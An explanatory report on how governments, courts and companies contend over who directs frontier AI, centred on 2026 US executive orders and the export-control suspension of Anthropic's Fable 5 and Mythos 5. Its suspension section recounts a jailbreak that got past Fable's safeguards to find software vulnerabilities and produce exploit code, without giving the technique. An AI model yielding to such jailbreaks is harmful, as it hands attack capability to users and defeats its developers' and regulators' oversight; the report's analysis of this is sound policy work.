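# How state institutions shape who directs frontier AI

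## What does it mean to direct frontier AI?

Frontier AI commonly refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build them. For most of these models' short history, governments treated them as commercial software. But in June 2026, US officials asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to hold back a new model and ordered Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to cut off foreign users. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both the US and Chinese governments as wanting a say in when companies release such models and who may use them.

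Directing, or steering, frontier AI means deciding what companies train, who may use it, for what purposes, and when it stops, or effectively blocking those decisions. A government rarely acts as a single body in this. A president, a ministry, a parliament, a court and an intelligence service hold different powers over a private company, and sometimes over one another. The United States, China, Europe, Britain and the Gulf monarchies arrange these bodies very differently. Whether the arrangement limits who can steer the technology is an open question.

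### Which models, and whose

The level of ability that counts as frontier changes as models improve. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, uses a definition under which frontier models "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model can drop out of the category without changing when a better one appears. This makes rules awkward to write, and an American executive order of June 2026 deals with the problem by letting officials set the test. The law firm Paul Weiss pointed out that their benchmarks may stay classified. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders still could not tell in October which models the resulting framework covered.

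Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same period (TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Their competitors include Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Tencent in China. The size of the gap between the two countries depends on how it is measured. On Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, Google, Meta and Anthropic held all of the overall top ten places in late November and the best Chinese model, from Moonshot, came 22nd, but Alibaba came ninth in Arena's web development table (IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). These votes reflect taste as much as ability, and OpenAI, which was absent from the overall top ten, came first when *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared models on specialist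 work such as chip design and finance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

Everyone else buys. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls the United States and China "producer states" and the rest, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

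Private companies produce frontier AI, which is a little unusual historically. The US Defense Department paid for the early internet and set its protocols. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) notes that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, with private capital and outside any public framework. Companies therefore make the default decision at almost every step described below.

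### Five decision points

**Inputs.** A frontier model needs chips, electricity and a lot of money. Chipmakers, utilities and investors decide whom to supply unless governments intervene, which they do mainly through export controls. These controls require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign persons or countries. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Approval allowed the companies to ship the chips but did not require them to, and none had shipped by that date. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

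**Training.** The company chooses what to train, on what data and how fast. Outside influence is hardest to find at this stage. Anthropic made its own decision in November 2026 to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for legislation to pace the whole industry. The closest thing to outside influence is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six companies. In December, the signatories promised to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee's review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these milestones gives an auditor the power to stop a training run.

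**Release.** The developer normally decides when to release a finished model. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked this of an American company before a release. OpenAI complied and delayed the general launch until July.

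**Access.** Once a company has built a model, it chooses which customers and countries to serve. Anthropic offered its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, only to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June 2026, it released two successors, Mythos 5 and the more restricted Fable 5. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both for every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* recounts the episode, which ended within weeks.

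**Use.** Contracts and usage policies define what a customer may do with a model. In July 2025, the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms, including its bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026, it asked Anthropic to allow any lawful military use, and Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, which changed what they could buy but left Anthropic's rules in place. The war secretary declared the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which lets agencies exclude its products.

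Release attracts most of the political attention, but it may be a poor stage for the main check. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), AI policy researcher Helen Toner says that commercial pressure will rush anything that has to happen before a launch, and that an unreleased model can still leak or do damage inside the company. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models each company holds. That would move the decision back towards training, where states so far do least.

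### The people and bodies involved

A chief executive (a president, prime minister or monarch) and a cabinet can act fastest because they can often issue orders without a new law. The civil service under them writes rules, issues licences and tests models. In the United States, an office originally called the AI Safety Institute, since renamed twice, does most of this testing.

Legislatures pass laws, approve spending and can summon officials and company heads. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the Democratic majorities elected to Congress in November 2026 to use hearings and subpoenas heavily. According to Tam's *United States*, several federal bills would impose binding duties on frontier developers, but only California's statute, which took effect in January 2026, was in force by November 2026. Courts decide whether the executive branch has stayed within the law, and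 they do not always agree. In the Pentagon dispute, a judge in San Francisco blocked enforcement of the designation in March, while an appeals court in Washington refused Anthropic a stay in April.

Security agencies both buy frontier AI and assess it. According to Just Security, the National Security Agency can use a secret procedure to place a model in the class that the June order covers. The last group is the companies, along with their owners and suppliers. Anthropic's owners have included stock-market investors since 19 November 2026. Politicians can also influence a company through its board. Nvidia's directors reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive that same month after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed them to.

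### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the legal right to decide. Real authority is effective control over a decision, and it often lies with whoever holds the information. Economists have modeled the gap between the two mathematically, and the GPT-5.6 launch illustrates it.

The June executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. It also expressly disclaims any mandatory licence or permit, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. OpenAI therefore kept the formal authority to launch when it liked, but it waited. The left-leaning Center for American Progress thinks the treatment of Anthropic two weeks earlier had served as an implicit threat. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), likewise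 saw an involuntary licensing regime under a voluntary name. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves private releases (ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reposted the story). That denial can be true even if companies behave as though they need approval. Fear probably doesn't fully explain OpenAI's decision to wait, since a source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on this launch since before Anthropic's models went offline.

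Project Glasswing offers a smaller, clearer example. Anthropic wanted to admit more companies to the project, and the White House refused. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had any legal standing in the matter, but Anthropic complied anyway.

The gap can also disadvantage the state, since a government may have full legal authority to decide but depend on the company to learn what decisions there are to make. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) notes that leading developers often know more than their customers about how they evaluate models, which internal thresholds a model has crossed, and how training went. Kim similarly argues that governments cannot see well where the technology is going because private firms built the foundations of AI without them, though she adds that the companies do not fully understand it either.

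State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, would close this gap, and it requires staff, expertise, money and information. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), examined a proposed framework in which a federal centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a launch, and a developer could release the model if the evaluation missed its deadline. On the Institute's reading, the requirement would constrain developers only as far as the centre's staffing and tools allowed. If the centre were understaffed, the requirement would, in effect, only delay a release briefly.

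### Blocking and commanding

A government that can stop something may not be able to get something done. The June directive went out late on a Friday, and by the next morning two of the world's most capable models were unavailable. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, which was more than the directive required. Blocking models this way takes little knowledge of how they work, which suits a government with few experts but also makes the method crude.

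Commanding a company is harder than blocking it. An official who wants a company to build something or remove a safeguard needs skilled people to do work they may object to, and needs enough expertise to tell whether they have done it properly. The Pentagon could shut Anthropic out of new contracts but could not make it supply a version of Claude without limits. Anthropic could only refuse, and had no say over what the military did with another supplier's model. OpenAI soon signed its own contract for classified work.

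Still, a government can sometimes use a block to make a company comply. Fried writes that the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable and Mythos, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to government access to future models before their release. The block gave the government leverage for a while. Such leverage fails when a company would rather accept the loss than concede, as when Anthropic chose exclusion in the Pentagon dispute.

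*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it while that can still change the outcome, and who answer for failing to do so. The paper finds that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them. By this standard, a government that can halt a release but learns of a danger only when the developer reports it has perhaps half of what control requires.

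### Why people disagree about who should decide

Some hold that elected governments must decide. Fried gives the Pentagon's version of this argument. On this view, interpreting technical-looking phrases such as "human in the loop" in a real operation is a legal and political judgment, which democracies assign to legislatures, courts and commanders. If every supplier brings its own restrictions, one operation may satisfy one company's policy and breach another's, quite possibly during a crisis. And a company that can suspend a service an army depends on has a veto over the state that nobody voted to give it. In Fried's account, the principle comes from Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which denies that technical power brings a right to govern. Some company heads accept part of this. Amodei argued in June 2026 that government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments.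 Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to see the proposal as an attempt to lock in Anthropic's lead. A harder problem is that the argument leaves open which elected government should decide. The June directive also cut off allied governments, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that Washington had just insisted that no vendor should be able to cut off the United States.

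Others hold that companies must be free to refuse. Anthropic argues that a developer cannot disclaim responsibility for what customers do with its systems. Another argument is that the people who trained a model are often best placed to see a danger that a general or regulator would not notice in time. *Final Authority in AI Governance* grants this but warns of "authority without consequence", which is a fair objection where those who set the rules do not live with the results. Kristian Stout, quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, fears that even a voluntary review could favour incumbents and give future administrations too much leverage over developers. Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, adds that strong-arming domestic companies damages American credibility abroad, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could leave,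 though at great cost.

The remaining camp would trust neither side with such power unchecked. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to letting a single officeholder do so in secret. If the rules are unpublished, it points out, an administration could give the newest model to one party's national committee before an election and deny it to the other, or delay one company's release while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested go ahead. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Rosenbacke and colleagues would first have companies publish a record of who made each consequential decision, and later add a supervisor with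 authority to stop them. Such checks take time, and they may be weakest in war. When the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, it cited the government's interest in securing AI "during an active military conflict".

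## Why might the structure of a state limit who directs it?

A state's structure limits who directs frontier AI only if it makes some decisions difficult for people who would otherwise make them. Four theories developed long before large AI models help explain how this happens. They concern who has to agree to a change, how a president can act without that agreement, who knows enough to use a legal right to decide, and whether a government can carry out its decisions.

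### Who has to agree

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Constitutions create some veto players, such as the US president, the House and the Senate. Others are parties whose votes keep a coalition government in office. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

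Each veto player accepts only policies it prefers to the existing one, so a new policy must be one they all prefer. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of policies they all prefer or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. When that set is small, large changes are impossible, a condition Tsebelis calls policy stability.

In a later book, *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis counts many veto players in the United States and Italy but only one each in Britain and Greece. European Union laws need the agreement of the Council of Ministers (the member governments), the elected Parliament and usually the Commission. Tsebelis also expects judges and officials to be more independent where there are many veto players, because legislators struggle to pass laws overruling them. On that view, an American agency has more freedom than a British one to reinterpret an old export statute.

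Tsebelis's theory predicts how easily policy changes, but not what the policy will be. In his example, many veto players keep public deficits high in a country used to high deficits and low in a country used to low ones. The effect on AI therefore depends heavily on the policy already in place. American companies make most decisions about AI by default, so having many veto players in Washington protects their discretion. The EU already has a general law on AI, and the difficulty of changing policy there should protect that law from repeal.

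Counting veto players works best where decisions depend on formal agreement. In China, authority is fragmented among ministries and local governments, even though the ruling party appears to be the only veto player.

### Acting without agreement

American presidents often change policy without new laws, which is a problem for a theory that predicts high policy stability in the United States. *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) argues that presidents can do this partly because the Constitution leaves the limits of executive power vague, and that they use this vagueness because they want a record of achievement. Presidents also act first, and to reverse an order Congress has to get a bill through committees and both chambers and then past a veto, while the president needs to block the bill at only one of those stages. According to a figure cited in the paper, Congress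 has overridden about 7 per cent of vetoes. Members of Congress mostly judge an order by its effect on their own voters, and few will spend effort defending Congress as an institution.

A simple example shows what unilateral action (changing policy by order, without a new law) can achieve. Government control over frontier AI runs on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a licence for every model). Current policy is at 6, and the president wants 2. The median legislator, whose vote decides an ordinary majority, wants 7. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes, and the legislator whose vote decides an override wants 4. The example assumes that Congress has a single chamber and that everyone prefers policies closer to their own position.

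No law can move policy from 6. If Congress passes a stricter bill, say 7, the president vetoes it, and the legislator at 4 upholds the veto because 4 is closer to 6 than to 7. A laxer bill, say 5, never gets a majority, since the median legislator prefers 6 to 5.

If the president can now issue an order, the best choice is to set policy at 4, the position of the legislator who decides a veto override. That legislator would be equally content with 2 or 6, so after an order at 2, Congress could pass a law just below 6 over the president's veto and undo almost the whole change. After an order at 3, Congress could restore policy to about 5 in the same way. After an order at 4, the deciding legislator already has exactly the policy they want, so no bill to change it can win two-thirds of the vote. The median legislator ends up three points from their preferred policy and cannot reverse the order.

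Suppose next that a court allows orders to move policy by only one point. The president orders 5. Congress would like to move policy back up, but the legislator at 4 prefers 5 to anything higher, so policy stays at 5. Without the court's limit, policy would have ended one point lower, and Congress could not have raised it again. Moe and Howell discuss courts at length but leave them out of their spatial model, so this step is an addition to it. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020) mentions a comparable "discretion" bound.

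Moe and Howell are themselves wary of this model, because they think such models understate presidential power when a real Congress finds it hard to respond at all. Foster (2019), in *Intra Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action*, raises a different problem. A Congress that foresees an order at 4 should compare its bills with 4 rather than 6. If issuing the order would hurt the president, for example by drawing public disapproval, Congress can offer a law that avoids that harm. Suppose the president would give up half a point on policy to avoid it. The president would then accept a law at 4.5, which the median legislator also prefers to 4. The deadlock at 6 therefore holds only while nobody expects an order.

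Executive orders are also limited by money and by whom they can bind. A president who needs new funds needs Congress to pass a bill, so the power to block bills is not enough. Presidents can partly get around this by starting small with money they already control, as Kennedy did with the Peace Corps. *Power without Persuasion* (Howell, 2003) notes that executive orders mostly instruct officials, and that the Constitution gives presidents no clear and immediate authority over private parties. Orders can still affect private firms indirectly, for instance through the terms of government contracts. For AI, this suggests that a president can easily change what agencies buy, license and test. Telling a company what to train should be harder, and building a large public alternative harder still.

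Moe and Howell expect presidents to be boldest in foreign policy, where organised voters have less at stake. Rudalevige (2016) likewise found that Obama had much more leeway over the use of military force than in the other areas studied. An AI policy that officials can present as national security should therefore meet less resistance than the same policy presented as consumer protection. Moe and Howell think courts threaten presidents more than Congress does, but they expect judges to side with the president most of the time, because presidents appoint them and courts rely on the executive to enforce their rulings.

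### Who knows enough to decide

Presidents and agencies can have the right to decide but be unable to use it well. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the right to decide and a subordinate who proposes projects. Its examples include a board and its managers, and a supranational authority and a country. In the case of frontier AI, the government is the superior and an AI company is the subordinate.

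The government and the company each put effort into learning what the possible projects would bring. The government learns everything with probability E and the company with probability e; otherwise, they learn nothing. An informed government picks the project it likes best. An uninformed government approves the company's proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. The company therefore decides in practice when it is informed and the government is not, which happens with probability (1−E)e.

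If e is 0.9 and the government is informed with probability 0.2, the company decides with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Raising the government's probability of being informed to 0.6 halves the company's real authority, to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, without any change in the law.

This calculation holds the company's effort fixed, but in Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects the superior to overrule it more often has less reason to investigate. If the burden of effort rises with the square of effort, the company's probability of being informed falls from 0.9 to 0.45 in this example. Its real authority drops to 0.18, and the chance that neither side knows anything rises from 0.08 to 0.22. If the company instead holds the formal right to decide, as American developers mostly do when they release a model, it can do as it likes whenever it is informed, however much the government knows.

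| Probability that the company decides | Government informed with probability 0.2 | Government informed with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government can overrule, company's effort fixed | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Government can overrule, company investigates less | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Government cannot overrule, company's effort fixed | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Expertise and legal authority therefore complement each other. In this model, a government that hires excellent evaluators but cannot overrule anyone gains little, except when the company is ignorant and takes advice.

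Several assumptions fit AI badly. One is that the two sides investigate independently and at the same time, whereas a government learns much of what it knows about an AI model from the company that built it. Another is that each side knows either everything or nothing, and that nothing goes ahead when neither is informed, although a real company may well release a model it does not fully understand. A third is that the company's favourite project never leaves the government worse off than no project would, but a dangerous model could leave it much worse off.

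Aghion and Tirole deal with that last case in a footnote. If some projects would harm the superior and the subordinate can prove which ones, an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate supplies the proof. A government with few experts could likewise withhold approval until the company shows that a model is safe. This works only if outsiders can verify the evidence, and they cannot yet do so reliably for many claims about frontier models.

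In the same theory, a subordinate gains real authority when its superior is overloaded or must decide urgently, even though the superior keeps the legal right to decide. A short review period before an AI model's release creates this urgency. A subordinate with several superiors can also gain real authority by playing them off against one another. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from its superior's shares less information when the superior can overrule it. The theory leaves out other kinds of power that companies have over governments, such as the threat to invest elsewhere.

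### Whether a government can carry it out

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of state power that people often conflate. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across its territory. A ruler can have plenty of one and little of the other. An ancient emperor could have a courtier killed on a whim but depended on local notables to run a distant province. A modern democracy cannot act so arbitrarily, but it collects tax from almost everyone's wages before they are paid. Mann rates the Soviet Union high on both kinds of power.

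The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models looks like despotic power in this sense, since the US government issued it without negotiation. But the company carried it out, and the government had no way to reach the users itself.

Mann attributes the state's independence from other groups to its central organisation over a defined territory, which they lack. Territory is therefore a rough guide to what governments can keep control of. Data centres, power stations and employees are all in some country, whose government can tax them and inspect or close the facilities, but a copied model file can be anywhere. A monarch with great despotic power and no frontier laboratory at home can offer land and money, but would struggle to decide what a company in California trains.

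Infrastructural power depends on officials. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, argues that discussion of AI rivalry focuses on chips, energy and capital and neglects officials. He credits China with a very effective digital government and several European countries with leading ones, and finds that the United States lacks a clear vision of what an AI-enabled bureaucracy would be. This is only indirect evidence about control of laboratories, because McBride writes mainly about how governments will use AI themselves, and a ministry can run a good digital identity system without knowing how to evaluate a training run.

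### Two objections

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, American law professors, would doubt that a state's legal structure does much to limit who directs it. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that Congress and the courts cannot restrain a modern president by law. Crises move too fast for either, legislators hand over broad powers in advance, and judges defer when the stakes are high. They think the limits presidents still face are political. Presidents need public support, they or their party face elections, and they need people to believe them. A president who wants to be trusted may accept constraints voluntarily, for example by appointing opponents or letting independent bodies investigate.

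Some evidence suggests that the structure of a state limits its leaders less than it appears to. Moe and Howell expect courts to side with presidents most of the time. In a more recent article in *PS: Political Science & Politics*, Howell writes that Trump has defied constitutional and statutory limits more routinely than any of his predecessors. If presidents under the same constitution differ that much, the constitution explains less of their behaviour than it seemed to. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models governments that use AI in their own administration, and shows how a new executive could learn which actions pass an inherited review and then weaken checks through steps that look lawful.

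The best reply to Posner and Vermeule is that political restraint depends on law more than they allow. Voters can punish only what they hear about, and presidents can issue national security directives that neither Congress nor the public gets to review. Legal rules such as duties to publish, fixed election dates and the power to summon officials determine how much the public learns and when it can respond. Political restraint also varies with the structure of the state. An unpopular decision about AI threatens a US president's party at the next election, while China's leaders face no such vote. This reply doesn't show that judges restrain AI policy, which remains a question for the cases.

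The other objection comes from international rivalry. If frontier AI brings a large military or economic advantage, a government that slows its own laboratories lets a rival state take the lead. Governments that see this will respond in much the same way, by supporting their strongest companies, guarding the technology and avoiding binding limits. Their constitutions would then affect the speed and style of policy but hardly its content. A Hoover Institution paper gives three reasons to take this objection seriously: restraint on frontier development is hard to verify, states comply with international limits only as far as it suits them, and the benefits of AI make long restraint unpopular.

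McBride's comparison of the United States, China, the EU and India offers limited evidence that institutions shape AI strategy. All four face the same competition and have chosen different strategies, but the EU and India lack leading AI companies. Their position in the race, rather than their institutions, may explain why they regulate or promote open systems. The United States and China are a fairer test because both have leading AI companies.

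Rivalry may also determine what governments want but not who makes the decisions. Two states could both be determined to win and still differ in whether a president, a ministry or a chief executive chooses which model to release. If rivalry makes decisions more urgent, Aghion and Tirole's model implies that real authority moves to whoever is already informed, which is usually the company. The Hoover paper treats rules on domestic applications as broadly feasible, and its pessimism is limited to development at the frontier. Institutions might therefore have a large effect on how AI is used but little effect on how it is trained.

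### Predictions that the country cases can test

- American policy on frontier AI should change mostly by order, and a new president should be able to undo much of it quickly. A binding federal law passed over a president's objection would count against this.
- A British government with a secure majority should be able to legislate on AI whenever it wants to. If it doesn't, veto players are not the explanation. EU rules should be slow to pass and equally slow to repeal.
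- Presidential orders should work best on purchasing, licences and exports, and on anything that officials can call national security. They should work worst where they need new money or have to make a private company build something.
- Courts should narrow or delay AI orders more often than they overturn them, and defer most during a conflict.
- A government that can overrule companies but employs few experts should approve nearly everything, except where it can insist on proof of safety first. It should intervene more often as its staff grows, and less often when deadlines are short. Expert bodies without the power to block should seldom change a company's decision.
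- Companies should volunteer less information once a government gains the power to overrule them, unless the two want much the same thing or the law compels disclosure.
- Rulers who face few domestic checks should be able to ban, fund or buy AI abruptly. Without skilled officials, and laboratories on their own territory, they should not be able to supervise training.
- If Posner and Vermeule are right, executives should retreat on AI after bad polls, lost elections or public anger, and seldom because of a ruling alone. A president who drops a popular AI policy because a judge said so would be evidence against them.
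- If rivalry outweighs institutions, the United States and China should grow more alike in who decides on training, release and access, above all when their models are close in ability. Lasting differences between those two countries would be better evidence for institutions than any contrast with Europe.

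## What can a US president order AI companies to do?

A US president can give orders to officials, but those officials can generally bind a private company only where a law lets them. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their models early. On 12 June, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both models off for everyone.

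### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Officials already had early access to some models by agreement. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government's testing office, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate their new models. According to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*, the companies would reportedly reduce or switch off the models' safeguards for these tests. Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

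That order doesn't require developers to hand over their models before release, though accounts of it conflict on this point. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), section 3(b) directs officials to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using a classified test of cyber ability. Developers could also give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The 30-day limit applies to the period before the partners receive the model, so it doesn't set a date for the public launch.

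Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licence, but the disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws give agencies. The order therefore neither authorised nor ruled out what the Commerce Department did ten days later.

The order also has practical gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer could decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order faces the budget limit that Moe and Howell describe, because it relies on money that Congress has already approved. The Treasury had made no specific request for 2027 to fund the cybersecurity clearinghouse it was supposed to set up.

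### The Fable and Mythos suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

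The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays Sacks's account that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and called the export control a last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws.

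Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and Business Standard published its report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The shutdown that followed also cut off American users, whom the letter did not cover.

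Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. Tom Brown, a co-founder, negotiated with Lutnick in person, while Dario Amodei stayed out of the talks, which Fortune (2026) reports helped reduce friction. Officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns.

They did so in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his warning that he could change the list "at any time". Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June, he wrote again that neither model needed a licence any longer, which ended what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls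 an 18-day standoff. Fable returned on 1 July.

Anthropic describes its side of the settlement in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised to:

- give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers to help test them;
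- notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic presents these promises partly as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much of what it promised resulted from the suspension. But some government influence continued after the legal restriction ended. On the day Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have access to Mythos.

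The government's case for the suspension is fairly strong when judged by the underlying model rather than the particular jailbreak. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept users of a public product from using those abilities, and someone had just got past a safeguard. If officials had waited for proof of harm, they could have acted too late.

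Anthropic replies that the jailbreak gave access to no special capability. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Commerce cannot recall a Chinese model, so withholding Fable did not keep this ability from anyone. The R Street Institute adds that the same technique works on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on which the government imposed no similar controls. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

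These tests come from a company with a stake in the results, and a harmless jailbreak doesn't rule out a dangerous one being found soon. But that risk would be a reason to examine every comparable model, which Commerce is not known to have done. In his public explanation, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026), which is a much looser test than whether a safeguard works.

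### Is prompting a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its power over export licences, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed regulations. Under the bureau's deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Indian engineer, it has exported them to India.

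The bureau can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

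Whether the law covers a hosted model depends on what is supposedly being exported. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fit the law best. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when somebody in Paris uses Claude, so a control on weights would apply to foreign employees who handle them but not to ordinary users. Rozenshtein warns that it could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

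A model's answers could be exports too. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. If Fable gave a foreign user the information needed to build one, that answer might well require a licence. But most answers contain no such information. To justify a ban on all answers, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, which is the factual point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the two models and did not mention any type of answer.

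Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is sceptical that access itself counts as an export. The user types a prompt and receives a reply without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

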